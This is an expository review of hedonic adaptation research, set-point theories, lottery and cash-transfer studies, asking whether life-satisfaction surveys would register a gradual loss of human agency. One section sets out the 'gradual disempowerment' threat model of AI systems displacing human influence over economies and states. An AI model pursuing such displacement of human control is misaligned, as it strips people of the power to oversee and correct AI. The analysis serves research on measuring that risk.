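# Hedonic adaptation and whether well-being surveys can detect a loss of human agency

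## What well-being surveys ask and why adaptation could mislead them

Subjective well-being is people's own report of how they feel about and judge their lives. Governments and researchers measure it with short survey questions, most often a single one about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and average the answers across a country. After a lasting gain or loss, people's answers often return partly or fully to their earlier level, a process called hedonic adaptation. Psychologists and economists have studied it mostly in relation to money, illness, bereavement and unemployment. Some researchers have recently warned that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may gradually take over decisions that people now make. If people get used to losing control as they get used to other things, a country's well-being figures could stay level while this happens.

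### The questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) writes the guidelines that national statistics offices consult when they put well-being questions into official surveys. The opening chapter of the current edition, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divides the subject into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, usually measured by life satisfaction. Affect means feelings, and affective well-being is the balance of pleasant and unpleasant ones from day to day. Eudaimonia is an old Greek word for living well, and eudaimonic well-being covers purpose, growth, competence and autonomy. The three can differ within one person, as when a new parent feels dreadful all day but still finds parenthood worthwhile.

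The exact wording of these questions matters because it affects whether any of them would register a loss of control. The table draws on the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) and on the inventory of survey questions that Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues compiled for economists in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (2023).

| Kind of well-being | Question | Scale | Who asks |
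|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Statistics offices in close to 90% of OECD countries, with small variations |
| Life evaluation, ladder form | Which step of a ladder do you stand on, if the top is your best possible life and the bottom your worst? | 0 to 10 | Gallup World Poll, in 142 countries in 2022 |
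| Affective | How happy, worried, calm or sad did you feel yesterday? | 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time) | Large household surveys; the UK asks about happiness and anxiety |
| Eudaimonic, purpose | How far are the things you do in your life worthwhile? | 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely) | Seven OECD countries regularly |
| Eudaimonic, autonomy | "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." | 0 (disagree completely) to 10 (agree completely) | Finland's Citizen's Pulse survey; the European Social Survey scheduled it for 2025 |

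Older surveys use coarser scales. The Eurobarometer has asked Europeans to rate their satisfaction on a four-point scale since 1974, and the General Social Survey has asked Americans to rate their happiness on a three-point scale since 1972. Surveys can also have low response rates. The UK's Office for National Statistics, which since 2011 has asked people how satisfied, happy and anxious they feel and how worthwhile they find the things they do, had a response rate of 17% in early 2023.

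Only the last row of the table comes close to measuring control, and few surveys include it. The OECD's core module, meant for the widest possible use, takes about a minute and covers life satisfaction, the "worthwhile" question and pain. The previous edition had three questions about yesterday's feelings instead of the one about pain, but the OECD moved them out of the core because they need very large samples to give a fair picture of an ordinary day. The autonomy statement is in an extended module for statistical offices that have room for more questions. Even the "worthwhile" question has spread slowly. The annex to the guidelines (OECD, 2025) lists the seven countries that ask it regularly: Canada, France, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom.

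Marriage researchers, personality psychologists, epidemiologists and gerontologists devised the older questions between the 1920s and the 1970s for their own purposes, which did not include measuring control. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that there is no particular reason why these questions should capture what economists now want from them. There is also no particular reason why they should capture agency. Benjamin and colleagues also distinguish between a person's answer to a survey question about happiness and how well that person's life is going, although people often use the word "happiness" for both.

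Governments now use these answers to inform policy. The UK Treasury tells civil servants how to include life satisfaction in cost-benefit analysis, and Canada uses subjective well-being as a summary measure that cuts across the other parts of its quality-of-life framework. In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should go further and make subjective well-being the single headline number for human progress, because it sums up the net effect of everything that matters to a person. The OECD also recommends the data as an early warning, because policymakers who ignore them may miss growing dissatisfaction that economic figures do not show. But a government that relies on average well-being will miss any problem that the average does not reflect.

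### How adaptation hides a change

Suppose a woman who rates her life at 7 moves from a cramped flat to one with a garden. In the first summer she answers 8. Three years later she answers 7 again. The garden is still there and she would hate to lose it, but it no longer adds anything to her answer. That is hedonic adaptation, and the lasting garden is part of the definition. Had she lost the flat and gone back to 7, she would simply have been reacting to a second change. (Her 7 might also mean something different by now, which researchers call scale recalibration.)

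Adaptation can also follow a loss. Suppose her employer brings in software that sets the order of her tasks, which she used to choose herself. She answers 6 for a while, then goes back to 7, though the software still sets the order. Someone with only her yearly scores would see a dip and a recovery, or no change if the dip fell between interviews. A country's average combines thousands of such answers, so it has the same problem.

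Burger and colleagues recount the economist Amartya Sen's 1985 objection that landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives may not report low well-being if they have adjusted to their circumstances. They reply that this may not matter much in practice, because homeless people typically do report lower well-being, and because national averages change over the long run, which they could not do if adaptation were complete. This is a good argument against the idea that people get used to everything, but it is weaker evidence that surveys would detect a loss of control. Homelessness also brings cold, danger and illness, so we can't tell from homeless people's low scores which of these hardships lowers them. Nor do long-run changes in national averages show that control affects well-being scores. Burger and colleagues also grant that living conditions can improve without a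 lasting rise in these scores, which is one reason they want other indicators used alongside them.

### Having control and feeling in control

Agency is the actual ability to make choices that affect what happens. A patient who can refuse an operation has agency over it, even if she never thinks about that choice. Perceived control is how much control people say they have. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing may believe that she made the lights change, but if the lights run on a fixed timer, she has perceived control without agency. A survey can measure only perceived control unless someone also checks whether people's choices have any effect.

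*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, makes the same distinction between automation that takes people out of consequential decisions and systems that manipulate how autonomous people feel. The manipulation does not always work, because people sometimes notice it. In one study the review covers, by Sankaran and Markopoulos, users of recommender systems felt that a "puppet master" was controlling them and that their apparent choices had been settled in advance. How often people notice is an empirical question.

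Agency can also be divided into personal control and collective influence. Personal control is agency over one's own day, work, home and money. A pensioner who picks her own doctor, meals and holidays has plenty of it. Collective influence is the power of people together to steer their economy, state and culture. Voters in her town have some if they can stop the council from closing the hospital. She could keep all her personal control while the town lost its collective influence, and she might not feel any difference for a good while.

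People can delegate decisions without losing collective influence, as long as they keep the power to take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and ties it to people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. On this account, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose this influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

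*Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes concerns about whole societies losing agency from effects on individual users, and studies the individual effects in real conversations with an AI assistant. In some of these conversations, the assistant writes complete scripts for personal decisions involving the user's values, and users appear to follow them word for word. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also became more common over time in the user feedback data, for reasons that remain unclear. A person who sends such a script to her sister has given up some personal control, but she may feel more in command of the situation than before, and a survey taken that week would record that feeling.

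Definitions in the AI risk literature tend to combine losing agency with feeling that loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously and may revise their ratings after reading one another's reasoning. Its definition of one risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", comes from an earlier taxonomy. The definition first describes the loss itself, in which people delegate key decisions to AI systems or AI systems make decisions that "diminish human control and autonomy". It then lists possible effects, starting with "humans feeling disempowered", followed by losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life and becoming mentally enfeebled.

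Read strictly, this definition treats the feeling as one possible result of the loss. But an expert rating how bad the risk is will naturally look at the results, and by that measure a population that has lost a great deal of control and feels fine about it looks better off than one that has lost a little and minds. All three results also happen to individuals, and none is a loss of collective influence. The scale on which the experts rated harm had ten areas, including physical injury, democratic norms and privacy, but none for loss of control as such. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the same definition word for word.

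### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gives the reason to care about the difference. It argues that economies, states and cultures now give people a fair amount of what they want, and that nothing guarantees this. People secure some of it through deliberate action such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper attributes more of it to these systems needing people in order to run. Labour has received around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so an economy that ignored people would have neither workers nor customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and police officers, and the soldiers and police might refuse orders. Even ideas need people to hold them, and a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

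AI weakens the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to harder ones, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions would then lose out to competitors that don't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. This could happen without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could protect people if another stopped doing so. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government, but it would no longer depend on them. The closest thing to a precedent is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

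An obvious objection is that rich democracies already look after people whose labour they do not need, especially retired people. Kulveit and colleagues would have to reply that pensioners are safe because they vote and because the state still depends on the working population. They do argue that votes matter less once a government can ignore voters with little consequence. That claim is hard to test because, by their own account, nobody has seen a society that could do without its people, and oil states differ from rich democracies in many other ways.

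The paper distinguishes two cases by how far the process goes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose influence. Labour's share of income tends towards zero, but people live well from capital, redistribution or a basic income. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them what to enact and even what the law is. Human culture may flourish while becoming marginal, which the paper compares to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever within states that they do not steer. Quality of life need not drop below today's level, and the paper describes growth as "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power".

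In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable, even though the economy is very rich on paper. The state may also turn hostile to the people it governs. Surveys would probably detect hunger and cold, but the paper notes that entertainment, and drugs that make it easy to stay in pleasant states of mind, might be cheap and plentiful. People's answers about how they felt yesterday could then worsen less than their living conditions.

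The claim to be tested is that in the relative case, where people keep their comforts but lose their influence, survey averages would not fall. The claim rests on two arguments. First, comfort would keep people's answers up, because the common questions ask about their own lives, which need not look worse. Second, people would adapt to any disappointment that remained. Kulveit and colleagues do not make the overall claim, and none of the indicators they propose, such as AI's share of economic output, is a well-being survey.

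Both premises of this argument could be wrong. When researchers asked people in twelve countries in the 1960s what mattered most for their well-being, they consistently named work as well as living conditions, family and health, and relative disempowerment removes work. Adaptation to a loss of control may also be slow or partial. The claim that surveys could miss such a loss is strongest for life satisfaction and weakest for the autonomy statement, which few countries include in their surveys. Evidence against the claim would be people who kept their income and comfort, lost control over their lives or their society, and still reported lower well-being years later.

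## Set-point theories and their revisions

A woman who rates her well-being 7 before moving to a flat with a garden, and 7 again three years later, seems to have a level to which her answers return. Psychologists call this level her set point. If everyone's set point were fixed for life, surveys would miss almost any lasting change, including a loss of control. If set points can move, we need to know which losses move them. Most psychologists leaned towards fixed set points until about 2000. Many then changed their minds because of results from panel studies, which question the same people year after year.

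### The hedonic treadmill

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a sensory stimulus against an "adaptation level", roughly an average of the stimuli they have met before. A 15-kilo box feels heavier to a mover who has spent the week carrying light boxes than to one who has spent it carrying washing machines. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell extended this theory to happiness in 1971. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes their version, in which people feel pleasure when their circumstances are better than their adaptation level and displeasure when they are worse. The adaptation level then shifts towards the new circumstances, and the feeling fades to neutral. People therefore need one improvement after another to stay happy, a pattern known as the hedonic treadmill.

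Brickman and Campbell drew some odd conclusions from this. They thought the happiest adults would be people who had moderately unhappy childhoods, because almost everything later would compare well. They also thought no policy could raise a population's well-being for long, since people would get used to any improvement. By the same reasoning, no loss could lower it for long.

In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein wrote the idea as two equations:

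L(t) = a · X(t−1) + (1 − a) · L(t−1)

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − L(t))

X is the person's circumstances, L is the adaptation level and u is how the person feels. The number a sets how fast the level catches up with circumstances, and f turns the gap between the two into a feeling. Suppose a is 0.5, c is 0 and the feeling equals the gap. If circumstances get worse by 1 and stay worse, the person feels −1 at first, then −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, although the circumstances have not improved.

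The constant c represents the effect of things that are good or bad regardless of what a person is used to. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a new romance, which feels good however many came before it. If being able to decide things for oneself has its own c, people who lose that ability will still feel worse after their adaptation level has adjusted, which the original treadmill theory does not allow.

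Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguished two ways a feeling can fade. The adaptation level may shift, as in the example, or the person may become less sensitive to differences. When a loss comes in small steps and the adaptation level shifts after each one, the next step hurts about as much as the last. If the person instead becomes less sensitive, each step hurts less than the one before, so a long series of small losses could produce hardly any reaction.

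### The lottery winners and the accident victims

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the theory in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes, 22 controls and 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed. All three groups rated their general happiness in the past, present and future, and how much they enjoyed everyday pleasures. On a scale from 0 to 5, the lottery winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took significantly less pleasure than the controls in everyday events, which fits the idea that a huge win makes ordinary pleasures seem minor by comparison.

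This study became the best-known evidence in the field, but it is usually cited in a form that its data do not support. Ed Diener wrote in his influential 1984 review of subjective well-being, "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls." The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cited the study in concluding that a lottery cannot buy happiness. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) dispute the popular version in the first footnote of *Does Happiness Adapt?* The accident victims reported lower well-being than the controls, a statistically significant difference. The winners reported slightly higher well-being than the controls. That difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two groups were equal.

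With 22 people in each group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) A real and worthwhile gain from the lottery could easily have gone unnoticed, but the accident victims' loss was still large enough to show up. In *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated from the 1978 data that the victims and the controls differed by 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. This corrected, among other things, Diener's own earlier summary.

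Readers believed the victims had adapted because they scored above the midpoint of the scale, when paralysed people were expected to be miserable. That difference shows only that outsiders predict badly. Nobody had measured the victims' happiness before their accidents, or the winners' before their wins, so the study could not show that anyone returned to an earlier level. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, adds that the prizes were mostly modest and that no one ever replicated the study.

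A 1996 study by Suh, Diener and Fujita has also been challenged. They counted the good and bad events people had experienced over four years and found that only events from the past three months predicted current well-being. They concluded that most events stop affecting well-being within three months. Luhmann and Intelisano object that the study never compared any one person's scores before and after an event. It also combined every kind of event into a single count, and the participants were students, for whom a bad event might be a poor grade.

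### Personality, genes and homeostasis

The treadmill could not explain why some people are cheerful for decades and others are not. Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing saw this difference clearly in an Australian panel study, and they also noticed, more surprisingly, that the same kinds of events kept happening to the same people. In their 1989 dynamic equilibrium theory, each person has a normal level of well-being and a normal pattern of life events. Both depend partly on personality, especially extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood) and openness to new experience. A man who changes jobs, falls in love and quarrels with his brother most years will not feel very different after one more such year. His well-being leaves its set point when events depart from what is usual for him, and returns as his personality brings back the usual pattern of events.

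Under this theory, people would notice a loss of control imposed from outside, because it would not be part of anyone's usual pattern. The theory's prediction is less clear if the change is permanent. Personality may lead someone to find work again after a layoff, but it can't restore a kind of decision that nobody is allowed to make any more.

David Lykken and Auke Tellegen's *Happiness Is a Stochastic Phenomenon* (1996) did the most to spread the term "set point". They measured the well-being of several thousand middle-aged twins. Education, family income, marital status, socioeconomic status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the differences between people, while genetic differences accounted for 44% to 52%. After retesting smaller groups 4.5 and 10 years later, they estimated that the heritability of the stable part of well-being approached 80%. They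 wrote that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller".

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with differences in their genes. It is higher when people live in similar conditions, because their circumstances then account for less of the difference between them. Later studies put the heritability of well-being at 30% to 40% on average, and higher when researchers look only at its long-term component. Even identical twins differ in well-being, so Luhmann and Intelisano think it makes more sense to speak of a set range than a set point. Lykken and Tellegen compared well-being to height, which is highly heritable, yet Europeans grew much taller over the twentieth century as food and health improved. Genes can explain most of the differences in height between people even when a shared change makes everyone taller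 or shorter.

Robert Cummins's theory of homeostasis is modelled on the regulation of body temperature. He holds that people have an inborn background mood, which the mind defends partly through habit and partly by reinterpreting events. Money and close relationships provide external protection. In his illustration, the mood stays between 70 and 80 points. A moderate difficulty pushes it only to the edge of that range, because the defence gets stronger. Only a severe difficulty pushes it outside the range, and even then the system usually regains control in time.

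Of all these theories, homeostasis gives the most specific reason to expect well-being data to stay flat during a gradual loss of control. A society could lose much of its control with no change in mood, then see a sudden fall. People who kept their incomes would also keep one of their defences against that fall. But the theory is hard to test, because almost any result fits it unless someone says in advance how large a challenge must be to overcome the defences. Steady mood can be taken as a sign that they are working, and a fall lasting years as a sign that they have failed.

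### A fading shock and a moved set point

Researchers can write all of this as a simple model. A person's reported well-being in year t is

R(t) = T + x(t) + e(t), with x(t) = φ · x(t−1) + s(t).

T is a stable trait, the person's set point. The slowly changing part, x, is autoregressive, meaning that each year's value depends on the one before it. A fraction φ (phi), between 0 and 1, of x carries over from one year to the next, and s is each year's new shock. The last term, e, is noise from things such as a bad night's sleep, a careless answer or the weather.

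If someone has a set point of 7 and a φ of 0.5, and we ignore the noise, a single shock of −1 shrinks to −0.5 after one year, −0.25 after two and −0.125 after three. This is the same series as in the treadmill example, because a φ of 0.5 has the same effect as an adaptation level that closes half the gap each year. The table compares this single shock with a fall in the set point itself and with a condition that causes a new shock of −1 every year.

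| Years after the loss | One shock that fades | Set point falls from 7 to 6 | New shock of −1 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 6 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 6.88 | 6 | 5.13 |

In the year of the loss all three people answer 6, so researchers can tell them apart only by interviewing them again. The answers in the last column settle at 5 because the effects of a constant yearly shock s add up to s/(1 − φ), which here is −2. The same formula applies to small shocks, so if someone suffers a loss worth −0.1 every year, her answers will fall by 0.2 and then stop falling, however long the losses continue.

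Lucas and Donnellan (2007), in *How stable is happiness?*, fitted a model of this kind to life satisfaction in two nationally representative panel studies. The unchanging trait accounted for 34% to 38% of the variance in people's answers, and the slowly changing part for another 29% to 34%. The remaining third or so was noise and moods that passed before the next interview. So a person's set point explains rather little of any one answer, and about as much depends on things that have happened in recent years. A 2015 meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack found higher figures for stable influences, 52% for life satisfaction and 42% for feelings, but these were still well below the 83% they found for personality.

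These shares also fit the way the correlation between people's answers falls over time. Diener and colleagues report that Germans' life satisfaction in one year correlates at 0.51 with their life satisfaction two years later, 0.45 after four years, 0.41 after six and 0.37 after eight. With a trait share of 36%, a changing share of 32% and a φ of 0.7, the model gives 0.52, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.38. At that φ, half of a shock is gone in about two years. But this rate is an average over everything that moves people's scores, from a new boss to a bereavement, so we can't use it to predict how fast the effect of any particular loss will fade.

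### The revisions

Diener and colleagues proposed five changes to the treadmill theory. In their revision, people often adapt, but adaptation is not inevitable.

1. Set points are not neutral. About three quarters of the samples that Diener had reviewed reported more pleasant than unpleasant feeling, and 80% of people in the World Values Survey called themselves very or quite happy.
2. Set points differ between people, partly because of inborn temperament.
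3. One person can have several. In the Australian panel, unpleasant feelings were about as stable over eight years as over two (correlations of 0.48 and 0.44), while pleasant feelings became less so (0.23, down from 0.37). People whose satisfaction with work rose did not always become more satisfied with their marriages.
4. Set points can change. In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people had moved significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more.
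5. People differ in how far they adapt to the same event. After marriage the average returned to its old level, but some people stayed well above their earlier scores for years and others stayed well below.

The third revision is the most relevant to a loss of control. If feelings, life satisfaction and satisfaction with work each have their own set point, a worker who loses discretion in her job might recover her good mood but remain dissatisfied with the job.

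In *Happiness*, Headey (2007) revised his own theory in light of German data. He averaged the yearly life satisfaction answers of 2,843 West Germans over five-year blocks to reduce the effect of any one bad year. Between 1985–89 and 2000–04, 5.5% of them rose by two points or more on the 0 to 10 scale and 11.4% fell by that much. Someone who rose two points overtook almost half the sample. Headey suggested that extraverted, neurotic and open people "roll the dice" more often, which makes them more likely to experience an event big enough to change their satisfaction permanently. The survey measured personality only in 2005, after the changes had happened, so a long decline could have made people describe themselves as more neurotic.

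Some of these people may not have changed set points, because in the model above, slow fluctuations around a fixed level can also leave someone well above or below an earlier five-year average. Headey's correlations are stronger evidence that set points move. Life satisfaction in 1985–89 correlated at 0.67 with the next five-year block, 0.55 with the one after that and 0.48 with the last. If φ is near 0.7, almost nothing of a temporary shock survives ten years, so fading shocks should have lowered the correlation very little between the third block and the fourth. The continued drop suggests that the supposedly stable part drifts too.

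The broadest test is *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of longitudinal data from 188 publications, with 65,911 people in 313 samples. It covered four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events (unemployment, re-employment, retirement and relocation). Most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than how they felt. After childbirth, judgements and feelings moved in different directions. Luhmann and Intelisano report that, in the wider longitudinal literature, people on average get used to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to widowhood more slowly, while unemployment and disability have more lasting effects.

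How desirable people consider an event did not determine the size of its effect. Judging how bad a loss of control sounds compared with bereavement therefore can't show whether people adapt to it. None of the eight events is a loss of control as such, although unemployment and retirement change how much say people have over their days.

More recent work supports the general picture but complicates some of the best-known examples. Buecker (2023), in *Subjective Well-Being Across the Lifespan*, repeats that major events tend to affect people's judgements of their lives for longer than they affect their feelings. Replication Index reviews individual events and concludes that adaptation is not automatic, with marriage as its clearest case. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed over 24,000 people for 15 years and found that on average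 people reacted to changes in marital status and then drifted back towards their earlier level. But many German couples live together for years before the wedding, so that earlier level already included the benefit of having a partner. Replication Index compares people by partnership instead. Germans who had a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.27 on life satisfaction, and those who had no partner in any of those years averaged 6.70. The gain from having a partner therefore appears to last, even though the gain from the wedding fades. Happier people may also find partners more easily, but people who were single in 2008 and had a partner by 2012 scored 7.30 over the period, much like those who had one throughout.

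In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. Replication Index suggests this happened because people judging their lives as a whole think of whatever comes to mind, usually relationships, work and health and rarely a sound roof, and not because the houses stopped mattering. The same could easily be true of control over one's decisions, which people may seldom think about until someone asks.

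### Stable differences and shared changes

The stability figures describe how people compare with one another, so they do not show whether the average for a whole population has changed. Suppose a change in society permanently lowers three people's life ratings by one point each, from 5, 7 and 8 to 4, 6 and 7. Their ranking is the same, and the correlation between the old and new ratings is 1. A researcher who looked only at correlations would report complete stability and miss the one-point drop in the average.

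Each of the usual circumstances explains only about 3% of the differences in well-being, but this finding doesn't show how much conditions that everyone shares matter. Every adult Norwegian has the right to vote, so that right can't explain why one Norwegian is happier than another, even if all of them would be miserable without it. Lykken and Tellegen's twins lived in one society at one time, so their data could not show what would happen if the society changed.

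Average life satisfaction differs between countries by more than one would expect if people adapted to everything. Around 2000, it was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia on a scale from 1 to 10. Diener and colleagues point out that a nation's wealth and its human rights record both strongly predict its average. Burger and colleagues argue that averages also move over the long run. Luhmann and Intelisano note rises and falls in countries that went through economic and political upheaval, such as Russia and Greece. *Change and stability* reports that in Norway, the odds of giving a higher life satisfaction score rose over 20 years by about 16% among people under 40 and about 32% among older people. So stable set points don't rule out that a shared loss of control would lower the average.

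A stable average also does not show that each person's well-being stayed the same, because some people's gains can offset other people's losses. The two-point rises and falls among Germans are barely visible in the national average.

The best studies of adaptation are poorly suited to measuring shared changes. To test whether marriage raises life satisfaction, Yap, Anusic and Lucas matched people who married with similar people who did not. Those who married returned to their earlier level, as previous studies had found. But the people who stayed single declined over the same years, so marriage had kept the others more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. This comparison works because only one group married. If a change affects both groups, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. Most evidence for adaptation, as *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation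 theory using Big Data* observes, comes from studies of single life events. To find out whether the effect of a shared loss fades, researchers need to compare whole populations, or one population before and after the loss. They then have far fewer cases, and many other things change at the same time.

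## Income gains: lotteries, cash transfers and economic growth

Researchers have studied income gains both among people who gain money while others do not and in whole countries that grow richer together. Income matters here because, in relative disempowerment, people become richer while they lose influence. The extra money could hide a fall in reported well-being caused by the lost influence, either permanently or, if people get used to the money within a few years, only briefly.

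### Lottery winners in Sweden

Richer people report higher life satisfaction, but money may not be the reason. Good health or a cheerful temperament can raise both income and satisfaction. Lotteries avoid this problem because, among people with the same tickets, chance alone decides who wins the most.

For *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (2018), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw. Some players had subscribed to a monthly lottery, and the researchers compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. Others had won a place on a television show through a scratch card and drew a prize there, either a lump sum or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The survey received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69%, from players who had won $277 million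 in total. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so it did not remind winners of their luck. The researchers had also publicly archived their analysis plan before they received the data, which stopped them from picking whichever result looked best.

Each $100,000 of after-tax winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The effect is small, but $100,000 spread over 20 years adds only about $6,000 a year, and the sample's median household income was $47,000. Lindqvist and colleagues also converted their result into the effect of a proportional rise in income. On that basis, doubling someone's income raises their life satisfaction by about half a point, nearly as much as the gap between Germans with and without a partner.

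The gain was no smaller among players who had won at least 11 years earlier. For them, the effect was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, larger than the average for all players. People who won in different years may differ in other ways. Nobody surveyed the players in the first five years after they won, so the gain may have been larger at first and then partly faded. But people had clearly not adapted completely more than a decade after the win.

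The prizes had much smaller effects on feelings, at 0.016 standard deviations for happiness and 0.013 for mental health, a score that counts recent symptoms such as poor sleep and strain. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Life satisfaction and happiness were highly correlated (0.86), yet the prizes raised satisfaction significantly more. In a summary by the Swedish Institute for Social Research, Lindqvist suggests that people answer the happiness question according to how they feel at the moment, whereas satisfaction is perhaps more about having what they think they can demand of life.

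Most of the gain in life satisfaction came through winners' greater satisfaction with their finances. Holding financial satisfaction constant reduced the effect of winning on overall life satisfaction by 73%. Winning did not significantly change how satisfied people were with their health, friends, relatives, home, neighbourhood or society.

Earlier lottery studies gave confusing results because most were too small. Lindqvist and colleagues put them all on the same scale and found that four of the five had standard errors at least seven times as large as those in their own Swedish study. A study that imprecise can reach statistical significance only by overestimating the effect. The exception was the 1978 study of Illinois winners, whose prizes were so large that its estimate for happiness, 0.014 per $100,000, is fairly precise and almost the same as the Swedish estimate.

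### Income and status in Germany

Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch (2007), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, reached a different conclusion about how long money helps. They used 7,812 West Germans' yearly answers to a life satisfaction question from 1985 to 2000. Their fixed-effects estimate compares each person with themselves at other times, which removes stable differences between people, such as temperament.

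To detect adaptation, they asked whether satisfaction this year depends on income in earlier years as well as on income now. Leaving out their other variables, such as health and employment, the result was

S(t) = 0.23·y(t) − 0.04·y(t−1) − 0.07·y(t−2) − 0.06·y(t−3) + 0.02·y(t−4)

where S is life satisfaction and y is the natural logarithm of household income. The negative numbers represent adaptation. If someone's income doubles and stays there, y rises by 0.69, so in the first year satisfaction goes up by 0.23 × 0.69, or 0.16 points. A year later the higher income also counts as last year's income, and its negative coefficient cuts the gain to 0.13 points. The gain is then 0.08, 0.04 and 0.06 points in the following three years. About 65% of the first-year effect has gone by the end, and the researchers could not distinguish the remainder from zero.

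They then did the same for status, which they measured with a prestige score for each person's job. The scores come from surveys in about sixty countries in which people ranked occupations. Moving to a more prestigious job raised life satisfaction, and the effect showed no sign of fading over four years and if anything grew. But a prestige score only ranks jobs against one another, so we can't infer from this result how people would respond if everyone's job lost influence at once.

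The evidence for adaptation to income is weaker than these headline figures suggest. When Di Tella and colleagues used three earlier years instead of four, which allowed a larger sample, the long-run coefficient on income was 0.14 instead of 0.08 and was statistically significant. Men, right-wing party supporters and the self-employed kept their well-being gains from income, while women, left-wing party supporters and employees lost theirs.

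To compare the two countries, we can put the Swedish estimate into the same units, which gives a long-run coefficient of about 0.73. This is about three times the German effect in the first year, before anyone has had time to adapt. Adaptation alone therefore cannot explain why the studies disagree. (Both are imprecise, and the lowest plausible Swedish value is close to the highest plausible long-run German one.)

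One likely reason is that ordinary raises come with other changes. A promotion may bring longer hours or a worse commute, and a fixed-effects estimate does not remove changes that arrive with the money. Ordinary income changes are also small. Two fifths of those in the German data were below 6%, and errors in reporting income can hide much of the effect of changes this small. Winners can also save a prize and spread it over decades, whereas a good year at work may not happen again.

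The Swedish study gives the better estimate of the effect of a large, lasting gain, because chance decided who received it. The German study is closer to how most people's incomes change. Neither gives a reason to expect money to improve day-to-day feelings much.

### A guaranteed income in the United States

A randomised trial in Texas and Illinois gave people regular payments instead of a windfall. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman has often said that some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, this belief drove the project, and OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments.

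*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave 1,000 adults on low incomes $1,000 a month with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month, and the payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised household income by about 40%. Around 96% of participants answered the final survey, an unusually high response rate.

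In the first year, people who received $1,000 a month scored higher than the control group, which received smaller payments, on every component of subjective well-being, including life satisfaction and the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. By the second year the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end, the people who received $1,000 a month scored slightly lower than the control group, though not significantly.

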